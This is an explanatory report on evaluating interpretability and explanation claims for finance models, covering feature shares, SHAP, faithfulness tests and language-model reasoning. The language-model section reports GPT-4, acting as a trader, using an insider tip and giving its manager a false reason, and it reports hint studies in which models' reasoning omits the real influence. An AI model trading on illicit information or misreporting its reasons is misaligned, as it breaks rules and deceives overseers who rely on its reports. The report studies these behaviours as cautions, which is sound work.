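# Evaluating interpretability claims for deep learning models in finance

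## What an interpretability claim about a finance model says

Deep learning uses neural networks to make predictions or decisions. These are programs with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on past data. Banks, funds and insurers use them to judge loans, choose investments and measure risk. Outsiders, and often the developers themselves, cannot follow a network's arithmetic, so developers commonly make an interpretability claim, which is a statement that people can understand how the model reaches its outputs or why it gave a particular one.

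In an invented example, a network divides a fund's money among shares, bonds and gold each month. This month it puts 20% in shares, 60% in bonds and 20% in gold, and prints "bear regime; volatility 45%, momentum 30%, yield curve 25%" beside the allocation. Volatility is how widely prices have swung lately, momentum is how far they have risen or fallen over recent months, and the yield curve is the gap between interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. These three inputs are the model's features. "Bear" is a regime label, a name for a period over which someone treats the market's statistical behaviour as constant. The percentages in the printed line are feature shares, the part of the output that an explanation method credits to each feature.

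Published systems come with very similar lines. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, trained a network to choose holdings in the 200 largest US companies. They averaged the size of each input's contribution, ignoring its sign, and scaled the averages into relative contributions. Shares scaled this way sum to 100% whatever the network does, so the total is no evidence that the explanation is complete. Because the sign is ignored, a line such as "volatility 45%" also doesn't show whether volatility moved money into bonds or out of them.

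### Five readers of one line

A developer reads the line to find faults. If the yield curve has a 25% share in a month when the interest-rate data never arrived, something in the code is broken.

A portfolio manager deciding whether to follow the advice may easily read too much into the features' shares, because a feature can drive the allocation and still lose money. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, traced features through to the results of portfolios that two kinds of model ran from 2006 to 2024. Some short-horizon signals had little effect on the holdings but caused a lot of trading, and trading costs could turn a helpful feature into a harmful one. About 10% of the yearly feature contributions to return per unit of risk passed a 5% significance test, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance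 alone.

A validator, who reviews models independently of the people who built them, wants to know whether the line is true of this network and would stay true in a market crash. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), which sets out the needs of six user groups, lists scenario analysis and stress tests for risk teams, and one month's percentages don't provide either.

Supervisors, the officials who oversee banks, need evidence that a bank's staff understand a model well enough to answer for it. This matters most where a model helps set regulatory capital, which a bank must hold to absorb losses. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, mentions that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to help set regulatory capital for credit risk.

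Customers mostly want to know the reason for a decision and, if it went against them, what they can do about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from insurance supervisors that has almost the same form as the invented line: driving history 40%, vehicle type 30%, location 20%. A driver can do little with these percentages. A counterfactual explanation, which names the smallest change that would have altered the decision, is often more useful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a lender that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000.

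Anyone who wants a model adopted benefits from making its explanations easy to read. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found that they treat accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding shapes whether people trust and use a tool. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, but a developer who encounters it has a reason to provide a short, plausible explanation whether or not anyone has checked it.

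### How a network arrives at an allocation

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, built a real model much like the invented one. Their network divides money among four US market indices, for shares, bonds, commodities and stock-market volatility. Each day it receives the closing price and daily return of all four over the past 50 days, which makes 400 numbers. A layer of 64 units combines them. In its simplest form, a unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and uses a fixed curve to convert the sum into an output. The units in this network also retain information from one day to the next. The last step produces four positive percentages that add up to 100. Investors call these percentages "weights" too, so this report calls them "the allocation". Deep networks usually stack several layers, but Zhang and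 colleagues deliberately used one.

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The computer runs the network over past data, scores the portfolio that would have resulted, and works out by calculus how the score would respond to a tiny change in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that raises the score:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (change in score per unit change in the weight)

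The learning rate sets the size of each step. The computer repeats this process, here for about 100 passes through the data. Nobody writes down a rule about bear markets or bonds, so any rule the network follows is a by-product of these steps.

The score in this case is the Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk:

Sharpe ratio = average return ÷ standard deviation of returns

A portfolio that earns 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. (The full definition first subtracts the return on a riskless asset, which Zhang and colleagues leave out for simplicity.) For models that forecast a number, such as next month's return, the common measure is R-squared:

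R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and any forecast worse than that guess scores below 0. Forecasts of asset returns tend to score close to 0 because most of what moves prices is unpredictable.

Neither measure means much when calculated on the training data. The 2020 network works out to about 19,000 weights, while its data, from 2006 to 2020, cover roughly 3,600 trading days. A network with that many weights can fit patterns that arose by chance. The remedy is to measure out-of-sample, on data not used to build the model. Zhang and colleagues held back 10% of the training data to choose settings, retrained every two years, and scored the network only on later dates, from 2011 to April 2020. With trading costs of 0.01% and risk scaled to a common target, its Sharpe ratio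 was 1.96, against 1.58 for the best of four fixed mixes of the same assets. At costs of 0.1%, the gap narrowed, with ratios of 1.40 and 1.30.

A test like this gives evidence about returns but not about whether "volatility 45%" is true, so a network can earn an excellent Sharpe ratio even when its explanation is false. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) accepts that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. People ask for interpretability when the test fails to capture something they care about. With markets, the obvious worry is that the coming years will not resemble the test years.

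Anyone with the file can print all 19,000 of the model's weights, but a single weight has no meaning by itself because its effect depends on the other weights and on the day's data. The units don't match ideas a manager would recognise, either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a study of language models in finance, describes units that respond to several unrelated things, which rules out a simple one-to-one map between units and concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, that a network can represent more things than it has dimensions by letting their patterns overlap.

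### Three claims and the evidence for each

Someone who calls the invented model interpretable could mean that people can read the model itself. The evidence is then the model, and the test is whether a person given the model and its inputs can work out the output in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to meet the same standard. A model that meets it is inherently interpretable. The rule "Hold 60% bonds when volatility is above 20%, otherwise 60% shares" qualifies easily, but the invented network does not.

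A model's type does not determine whether people can understand it. Lipton points out that a linear formula with many terms, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A readable coefficient can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age. Some systems are readable only in part. *RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sorts market conditions into low, medium and high volatility by ranking the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, against its values over the past 252 trading days. The two cut-offs averaged 17.8 and 23.1, and a person could check the rule with a spreadsheet. The system then forecasts returns by combining the output of large collections of decision trees, which a person could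 not check as easily.

A different claim is that a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training, describes the model correctly. Feature shares are explanations of this kind, and many come from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values (each feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added). The developer has to establish faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility, how reasonable the explanation seems to a person, is not enough, because a plausible explanation may be unfaithful. Evite and colleagues raise this concern about language models that turn feature shares into prose. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the network. For example, the developer can change the volatility input, run the network again, and check whether the allocation responds as the explanation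 implies.

Developers sometimes conclude more from a faithful explanation than it supports. A SHAP value measures how much a model's output depends on an input, so it can't show whether that dependence is spurious. In *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, Raj (2025) computed SHAP values for an allocation network and found that the Treasury-bill spread and recent volatility ranked highest. Raj says these findings "improve trust" because they demonstrate that meaningful economic patterns, rather than spurious correlations, shaped the decisions. But if the network had learned a spurious link to the bill spread, a faithful explanation would also give the spread a large share.

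It also matters which model the explanation describes. Liu and Yang's main network had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.94, but their worked example, on the software company Oracle, uses a variant with five standard published factors and a Sharpe ratio of 0.24. An explanation can also correctly describe a wrong decision. In the Oracle example, the contributions for December 2020 pointed to a bet against the overall market, but the market reached record highs that month and the position lost money.

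The word "bear" suggests another claim, that part of the network corresponds to a market concept. But the label may come from a separate statistical model that sorts the market into regimes. If the developer only prints that model's result next to the allocation, "bear" describes the market and gives no information about the network. In Raj's system, the regime probabilities are among the network's inputs, so the network could use them, but their presence doesn't prove that it does.

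Boukardagha (2026), in *Explainable Regime-Aware Investing*, gives the probabilities a definite job. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen market states from observed data, supplies a probability for each regime, and the method computes the expected returns of shares, bonds, gold, oil and the dollar as a weighted sum:

expected return = sum over regimes of (probability of the regime × expected return in that regime)

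The risk estimates combine in the same way, and an optimiser turns both into an allocation after allowing for trading costs. Because the label's role is written into the formula, anyone can calculate how the optimiser's inputs change if the probability of a bad regime rises by ten points.

A network has no such formula, so researchers must look for the concept inside it. Roy and colleagues trained a six-layer network on about 21 years of daily data for large US companies. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a longer list of internal features, only a few of them active at a time. In an earlier version of the work, these features appeared to identify bull, bear and sideways markets perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (the score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). After the researchers removed the inputs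 that overlapped with the definition of the labels, and stopped training the network to predict regimes, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.364 for an untrained network. The original findings had passed conventional checks, which is a reason to distrust a match between an internal feature and a label on its own. Better evidence would include labels that share no data with the inputs and a comparison with an untrained network. A part of the network can also match a concept without influencing the output, so researchers have to alter that part and check whether the allocation changes.

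### Explainability and interpretability

People in finance use the terms "explainability" and "interpretability" but do not agree on which is which. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, or how it arrived at the output. An inherently interpretable model is therefore also explainable, but the reverse does not hold, since someone can give reasons for a network's output even if its workings remain obscure. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor may well find that a model is explainable or interpretable to a certain extent.

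*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, reverses the two terms, linking explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why". NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions. US regulatory agencies also define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority ties it to how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. So a bank that asks a vendor for an "explainable" model may receive a description of the mechanism when it wanted reasons for individual outputs.

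Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. In 2016, Lipton found no formal technical meaning for the term, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls it "ill-defined". Evite and colleagues avoided the problem by asking their interviewees about "ease of understanding".

From here on, this report follows the Financial Stability Institute paper in using "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it works inside. "Interpretability claim" covers both, because developers use "interpretability" for both. The feature shares in the invented line are an attempt at explainability, while a claim to have found a bear-market detector among the network's units is about interpretability.

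Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation identifies the inputs behind one output, such as this month's 60% in bonds. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with individual customers. The invented line could be either kind. Suppose volatility had a share of 80% in one month and 10% in the next. Its average share would be 45%, which is wrong for both months, so nobody can check a feature share without knowing the date or period it covers. The importance of the inputs did vary over time in the 2020 network of Zhang and colleagues, although the most recent days always counted most.

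## What it takes for an explanation to be faithful

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, defines an explanation as faithful if it reports what the model does, as opposed to what a person would do with the same input. The invented network's explanation, "volatility 45%, momentum 30%, yield curve 25%", is faithful if those features moved the allocation in roughly those proportions. It is plausible if a portfolio manager finds it reasonable, and stable if it barely changes when the inputs change slightly or the developer retrains the network. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) adds that the settings of the explanation method can also change the explanation.

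An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. A program that printed the same three percentages every month would be stable, and most managers would find its output plausible, but the output would carry no information about the network. If a coding error made the allocation depend on the day of the week, a faithful explanation would give the day of the week a large share, which managers would find implausible. Faithfulness can also require instability. Suppose the network moves heavily into bonds once volatility passes 20%. Compared with an average month, volatility matters a great deal at 20.1% and hardly at all at 19.9%, so an explanation that was the same for both months would be wrong about one of them.

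Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that don't always agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a pair of measures based on removing features:

comprehensiveness = output with all features − output without the top-ranked features

sufficiency = output with all features − output with only the top-ranked features

If removing volatility and momentum lowers the bond allocation from 60% to 35%, comprehensiveness is 25 points. If keeping only those two inputs gives an allocation of 57%, sufficiency is 3 points. A good ranking of inputs should produce a large comprehensiveness value and a small sufficiency value. But if the network can reach the same allocation from the yield curve alone, removing volatility and momentum changes little, so the same explanation does well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness.

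An explanation can also be right about a feature's importance but wrong about its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared local and global explanations of the internal features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Local explanations were better at direction, but their advantage on importance disappeared once the researchers accounted for how active each internal feature was.

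### The model, the data and the market's causes

"Volatility matters" could be a claim about the network, past data, or what makes prices move. Rerunning the network with altered volatility tests only the claim about the network. The claim about past data is that poor share returns tended to follow high volatility, and testing it requires a statistical analysis of the returns themselves. The causal claim is stronger, because volatility could help forecast losses without causing them. For example, forced selling by indebted funds could both raise volatility and depress prices.

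People often treat an explanation of the network as an explanation of the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input. In 42% of the papers, the researchers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data.

Ragodos and colleagues tested how wrong explanations can be by simulating 5,000 loan applicants and writing the approval rule themselves, as a weighted sum of the applicants' features plus noise. A small neural network learned to predict approvals with 86% accuracy. Credit score had the largest weight in the rule, but for one approved applicant, a married man with no late payments, SHAP ranked late payments first. It also gave marriage a negative contribution, although marriage had a slightly positive weight in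 the rule.

The result for late payments may be faithful. A Shapley value reflects how far an applicant's figure is from the average, and this man had no late payments, while the simulated applicants averaged 12 in two years. The same reasoning can't explain the wrong sign for marriage. Either the network learned the relationship incorrectly or SHAP estimated it badly, and we can't tell which by comparing SHAP with the rule. Even the correct weights would only be associations. As Ragodos and colleagues point out, treating them as causal effects requires further assumptions, such as that no relevant variable is missing.

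Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap. A reliability check compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares an explanation with the model. Neither uses information about how the outcomes come about. If two networks forecast every return perfectly, but only one did so through calculations that mirror the market's workings, both would pass both checks. Passing therefore cannot show which network resembles the market.

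A developer could build a causal assumption into the network's design, but the knowledge of the market would then come from that assumption. Oh and Jin accept that someone who only wants predictions doesn't need any of this. An investor could take the same view as long as the predictions keep working.

### From explanation to trust

A developer who offers an explanation as a reason to trust a network with money relies on four premises:

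1. The explanation matches the model.
2. The model matches the market.
3. That match will last.
4. A person can use the explanation to notice when the model is failing.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An explanation can fail to match the model because the method that produced it only estimates the features' effects, or because the explanation describes an earlier version of the model. The tests in the next part of this section check whether an explanation matches the model.

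A model can have excellent past results and still fail to match the market. Language models learn from text that records what markets did, so testing them on those same years partly measures memory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade, cites a finding that such models' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the date their training text ended. Explanations of every earlier trade could therefore be faithful even if the model has much less skill than its record suggests.

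A correlation that is real in the training data can also fail to hold on new data. Oh and Jin discuss networks that learned to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. When researchers swapped the markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, so the explanations were faithful. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks had learned to tell the sources apart and lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

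Testing at new hospitals revealed that fault, but some faults go undetected in every available test. Suppose that in all the years of data, inflation fell whenever share prices fell. A network that buys bonds when inflation falls and another that buys them when shares fall would have identical test results. Only a month in which shares fell and inflation rose could distinguish them. Oh and Jin make the same point about a patient who is ill but positioned on the table like a healthy one. A developer can invent such a month and feed it to the network to see which feature it depends on, but how the market would respond to that month remains unknown.

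Finally, a person may look at a faithful explanation of a failing model and miss the problem. The X-ray explanations showed the side markers just as they showed lung tissue, and people recognised the problem only because they knew what radiologists examine. "Volatility 45%" is harder to judge, since volatility seems a sensible input whether or not the learned relationship is an accident. Ren and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, which weakens human sign-off. Nor do faithful reasons guarantee acceptable conduct. In a pricing experiment they cite, the model with the most faithful written reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

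*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is less pessimistic, arguing that imperfect post hoc methods can still give justified scientific understanding. It differs from Oh and Jin less than it seems to, because they also allow a faithful explanation to suggest hypotheses, as long as someone tests them against outside evidence. If an explanation attributed a large share to volatility, for example, a fund would have reason to investigate how the relationship behaved in past crises.

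### Deletion tests

The usual test of faithfulness deletes features in the order the explanation ranks them and checks whether the output changes faster than it does when features are deleted at random. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applied this test to 30 series of sales figures. Masking the top-ranked points changed the forecasts much faster than masking random points, and the result held in five repetitions with different background data. But the variation between series was about as large as the average advantage, so a good average score would not show that the explanation of any single forecast is faithful.

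A network needs a number in every input, so "deleting" a feature means replacing its value. If a developer sets volatility to zero during a crash, the network receives a combination that no market has produced, and its output may change because the input is unrealistic. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement also strongly affects which explanation method scores best. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore scores methods under more than one kind of replacement. Vascotto and colleagues test stability on tabular data using altered inputs that stay close to real ones, and the same precaution would suit deletion.

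Another remedy is to delete the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, train a new network on what remains, and measure the loss of accuracy. The new network is trained on data with the same gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. When researchers introduced this test in 2019, many popular explanation methods did no better than random deletion. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test was often at fault. If a developer deletes recent volatility but leaves in the VIX, the new network can recover most of the lost information, even though the original network relied on the deleted feature.

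Cai and colleagues also point out that deleting features from the highest score to the lowest leaves the strongly negative ones in place. These can be highly informative, because evidence against one answer is often evidence for another, and a new network can learn to use them.

Their solution reverses the test by keeping the top-ranked features and deleting the others. A good explanation should then preserve accuracy. In an image example with 90% of the features removed, this version produced over 20% higher accuracy than the original test, which suggests that the explanation had identified useful features after all. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the retrained network differs from the one the developer wants to explain. The variant from Cai and colleagues that needs the least computation retrains only the final layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes. It runs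 about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original network intact.

### Untrained and retrained copies

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone erases the learning. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) tested this on networks that classify text, including financial headlines, by replacing the weights in the layers trained for the task with random numbers and repeating the deletion test. The explanations still beat random deletion. In one case, deleting words in the order SHAP ranked them changed the prediction after about half as many deletions as random order required. A developer who reports that an explanation "beats random" should therefore also report the score for an untrained copy.

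This test also has a weakness, because an untrained network still performs a calculation that an explanation can describe faithfully. The networks in the 2021 experiments also kept their general language training, so they were not completely untrained. If the explanations for the trained and untrained networks clearly differ, the method responds to what the network learned, but the explanation could still be wrong.

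The same researchers trained second copies from different random starting points, and the copies made nearly the same predictions. To test whether the explanations were also similar, they compared the top quarter of words in each pair, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists. For SHAP, the overlap averaged 65% between trained copies and 29% between a trained and an untrained copy. For a simpler method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, the overlap was 68% between trained copies and 69% between a trained and an untrained copy, so that method could not distinguish a retrained network from one that had never learned the task.

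To compare whole rankings, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of features. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Suppose the invented network has a fourth feature, the credit spread, which is the extra interest that risky borrowers pay.

| Feature | Rank in copy A | Rank in copy B | Squared difference |
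|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Momentum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yield curve | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Credit spread | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (4 × 15) = 0.8. Four features have only 24 possible orders, and 4 of them score 0.8 or more against copy A, so a random order would score that high one time in six. Swapping the two least important features would also give 0.8, although a manager would care much more about a swap at the top.

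A low correlation may mean that the explanation method is erratic, or that the copies really use different features to reach the same predictions, which can easily happen when features overlap as much as financial ones do. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because a method can make the same mistake on every copy. Ragodos and colleagues found that averaging the explanations of several accurate models brought them closer to the truth about the data. However, an average over ten networks may not describe the one used to manage the money.

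### Data with a known answer

With simulated data, researchers can compare an explanation with a rule they wrote themselves. In the loan simulation, Ragodos and colleagues scored explanations on whether each feature had the right sign, whether the ranking was right (using Spearman's formula), and whether the most important features ranked highest. Neither SHAP nor LIME did well, and SHAP did worse than LIME on all three. Dividing each Shapley value by the difference between the feature's value and its average helped but did not remove the problem.

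As the marriage example showed, a wrong answer in such a test may come from an error in the network rather than in the explanation. A developer can tell which by changing the feature and checking how the network's output changes. Success in the test is hard to generalize to real markets, where nobody knows the rule and features overlap more than in most simulations.

A researcher can also plant a known change in real inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* inserted or deleted expressions of sentiment and checked whether the explanations picked out the relevant internal features. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the explanations scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 and 0.51 for deletions. A separate reading of the network's activity registered the deletion correctly in 77% of pairs, so the information was still there. The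 explanations probably did worse on deletions because a deletion shifts many internal features slightly. Explanations of this kind may therefore be better at showing that a warning sign is present than that a reassuring one has gone.

### When a language model gives reasons for a trade

A language model can choose a trade and write a paragraph justifying it. The paragraph is easier to read than a list of feature shares, but no formula links it to the trade. Ren and colleagues classify such reasons as claims to test, not records of what happened. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received an insider tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually reported a different reason to its manager.

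A language model's stated reasons can fail to match its output without anything like concealment. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put language models in a laboratory market and found that their written reasons sometimes did not match their price forecasts, particularly around turning points. They attribute this to randomness in the models' text generation. Human explanations are not a reliable standard either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

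Researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek R1. In the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time.

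*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning left out the hint in about 30% of those cases. The omission rate ranged from 10% to 60% across models and was not strongly related to model size. Young's rate for R1 was 25%, far below Anthropic's 61%, but Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to R1 explain the difference. Judging the same responses by a second method also lowered the overall omission rate from 30% to 17%. These figures therefore don't establish that models have become more likely to disclose hints since 2025.

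Models did not mention 64% of the hints that told them they had given the same answer before, 46% of those that cited a professor's opinion, and 21% of those that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers. If trading models behave similarly, they are most likely to leave out the influence of their own earlier recommendations and of senior analysts' views.

It also matters which text a firm keeps, because many models produce a long working text before their final answer. Young used a rough keyword search and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that stores only the final answer would lose most of these mentions, although *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cautions that a model can mention a hint without describing its influence accurately.

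*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested faithfulness directly on financial tasks. Four small language models estimated the chances of company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of securities licences. AlMarri and colleagues then asked each model whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answers with the directions that SHAP found in the model's own predictions. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the wording, compared with 33% for guessing. They suspect that the models responded to the everyday associations of feature names such as "profit".

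The SHAP values in this experiment were estimates based on only four orderings of the features, so some of the disagreement may be SHAP's error. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a related study of loan defaults, treats a model's self-explanations as unverified until someone has compared them with its behaviour, which is a sensible rule for a model of any size.

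The main objection to the hint tests is that a model could answer their questions without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model may need written reasoning for a trade that requires several steps of calculation, but probably not for a buy decision prompted by one headline. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that information from the prompt reach the answer through the written reasoning. Reasoning that agrees perfectly with the answer can fail this requirement, because the model may have taken the answer straight from the prompt. To check, a developer can alter the written reasoning and see whether the trade changes.

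The developer can also test an explanation by changing the cause it cites. Suppose a model buys a share and cites an analyst's upgrade. The developer can remove the upgrade from the input and run the model again. This takes many runs with and without the upgrade, because Ren and colleagues report that leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. If the model buys in 92 of 100 runs with the upgrade and 90 of 100 without it, the upgrade had little or no effect on the purchase, even if the model's explanation sounds sensible.

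## What feature shares measure

Before anyone can check "volatility 45%", they need to know what it is 45% of. Suppose the invented network holds 40% in bonds on average and 60% this month, which leaves 20 points to explain. (Its holdings of shares and gold would each have their own feature shares.) SHAP divides the 20 points using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting a team's winnings among its players:

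φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and n is the number of features. S is any set of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in it. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1. The term v(S) is the network's expected output given only the values of the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

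With invented figures, the calculation for volatility looks like this:

| Features already known | Bonds without volatility | Bonds with volatility | Change | Fraction of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1/3 |
| Momentum | 44% | 54% | 10 points | 1/6 |
| Yield curve | 44% | 52% | 8 points | 1/6 |
| Both | 52% | 60% | 8 points | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the changes is 9 points. The same eight allocations give 6 points for momentum and 5 for the yield curve. Dividing each figure by their total, 20, gives the printed shares of 45%, 30% and 25%.

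Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal values, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those functions. The proof takes v as given, but v is a choice, as *Shapley in Context* (2026) points out in a study of financial text. As in a deletion test, someone has to decide what replaces the features that are "not yet known".

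### One model with two sets of shares

A simple model with two inputs, x1 and x2, shows how much this decision matters. It returns x1 and ignores x2. Both inputs have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.9. Today both equal 1, so the prediction is 1.

One convention is to draw the absent feature independently of the known ones, from its whole history. If only x2 is known, the expected output is then the average of x1, which is zero. The other is to draw the absent feature conditionally, from cases that match what is known. If the two features are jointly normal, x1 averages 0.9 when x2 equals 1, so the expected output is 0.9.

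| Known features | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders. With independent draws, x1 adds 1 whether it comes first or last, and x2 adds nothing, so the shares are 100% and 0%. With conditional draws, x1 adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.1 if it comes after x2, which averages 0.55. x2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, which averages 0.45. The shares are therefore 55% and 45%, although the model and the prediction are the same.

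Researchers call the convention with independent draws "interventional" or "marginal", and the other one "conditional" or "observational".

### The case for each convention

The obvious argument for the interventional convention is that the model never uses x2. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through nearly the same example and calls the conditional result misleading. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the two conventions on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked ones to their averages one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. The design nearly guaranteed this, because the model was linear before conversion to a probability, and in a linear model a feature's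 interventional Shapley value is exactly the drop in output from setting that feature to its average. A rejected applicant would still want the interventional ranking, because it better identifies which changes lower the predicted risk.

The main objection to independent draws is that, like deletion, they can produce unrealistic inputs. In the example, when x2 equals 1, x1 falls below zero only about 2% of the time in real data, but half the time with independent draws. These unrealistic inputs don't distort the shares for a model that returns x1, but they could for a deep network.

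The conditional convention suits someone who cares more about the data than about one particular model, such as an investor looking for characteristics that go along with high returns. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, so the conditional ranking, which spreads credit across the group, recovered more of the 40.

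Conditional shares can also reveal a proxy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods. If a lender leaves ethnicity out of a model but includes the postcode, ethnicity has an interventional share of zero, but its conditional share could be substantial. Chen and colleagues observed this in a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths. Body mass index had a nonzero conditional share even though it wasn't an input. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find proxies.

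Conditional shares require a model of how all the features relate to each other, and errors in that model carry over into the shares. The shares also depend on which unused features the analyst lists. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the list, the shares of the other features went down. In the two-input example, leaving x2 off the list would return x1's share to 100%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether the application is explaining the model or exploring the data, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction. The interventional convention therefore suits a validator who wants to know what a network does with volatility, though the validator also needs to check how unrealistic the inputs were. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a compromise that restricts the interventional calculation to realistic combinations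 of inputs.

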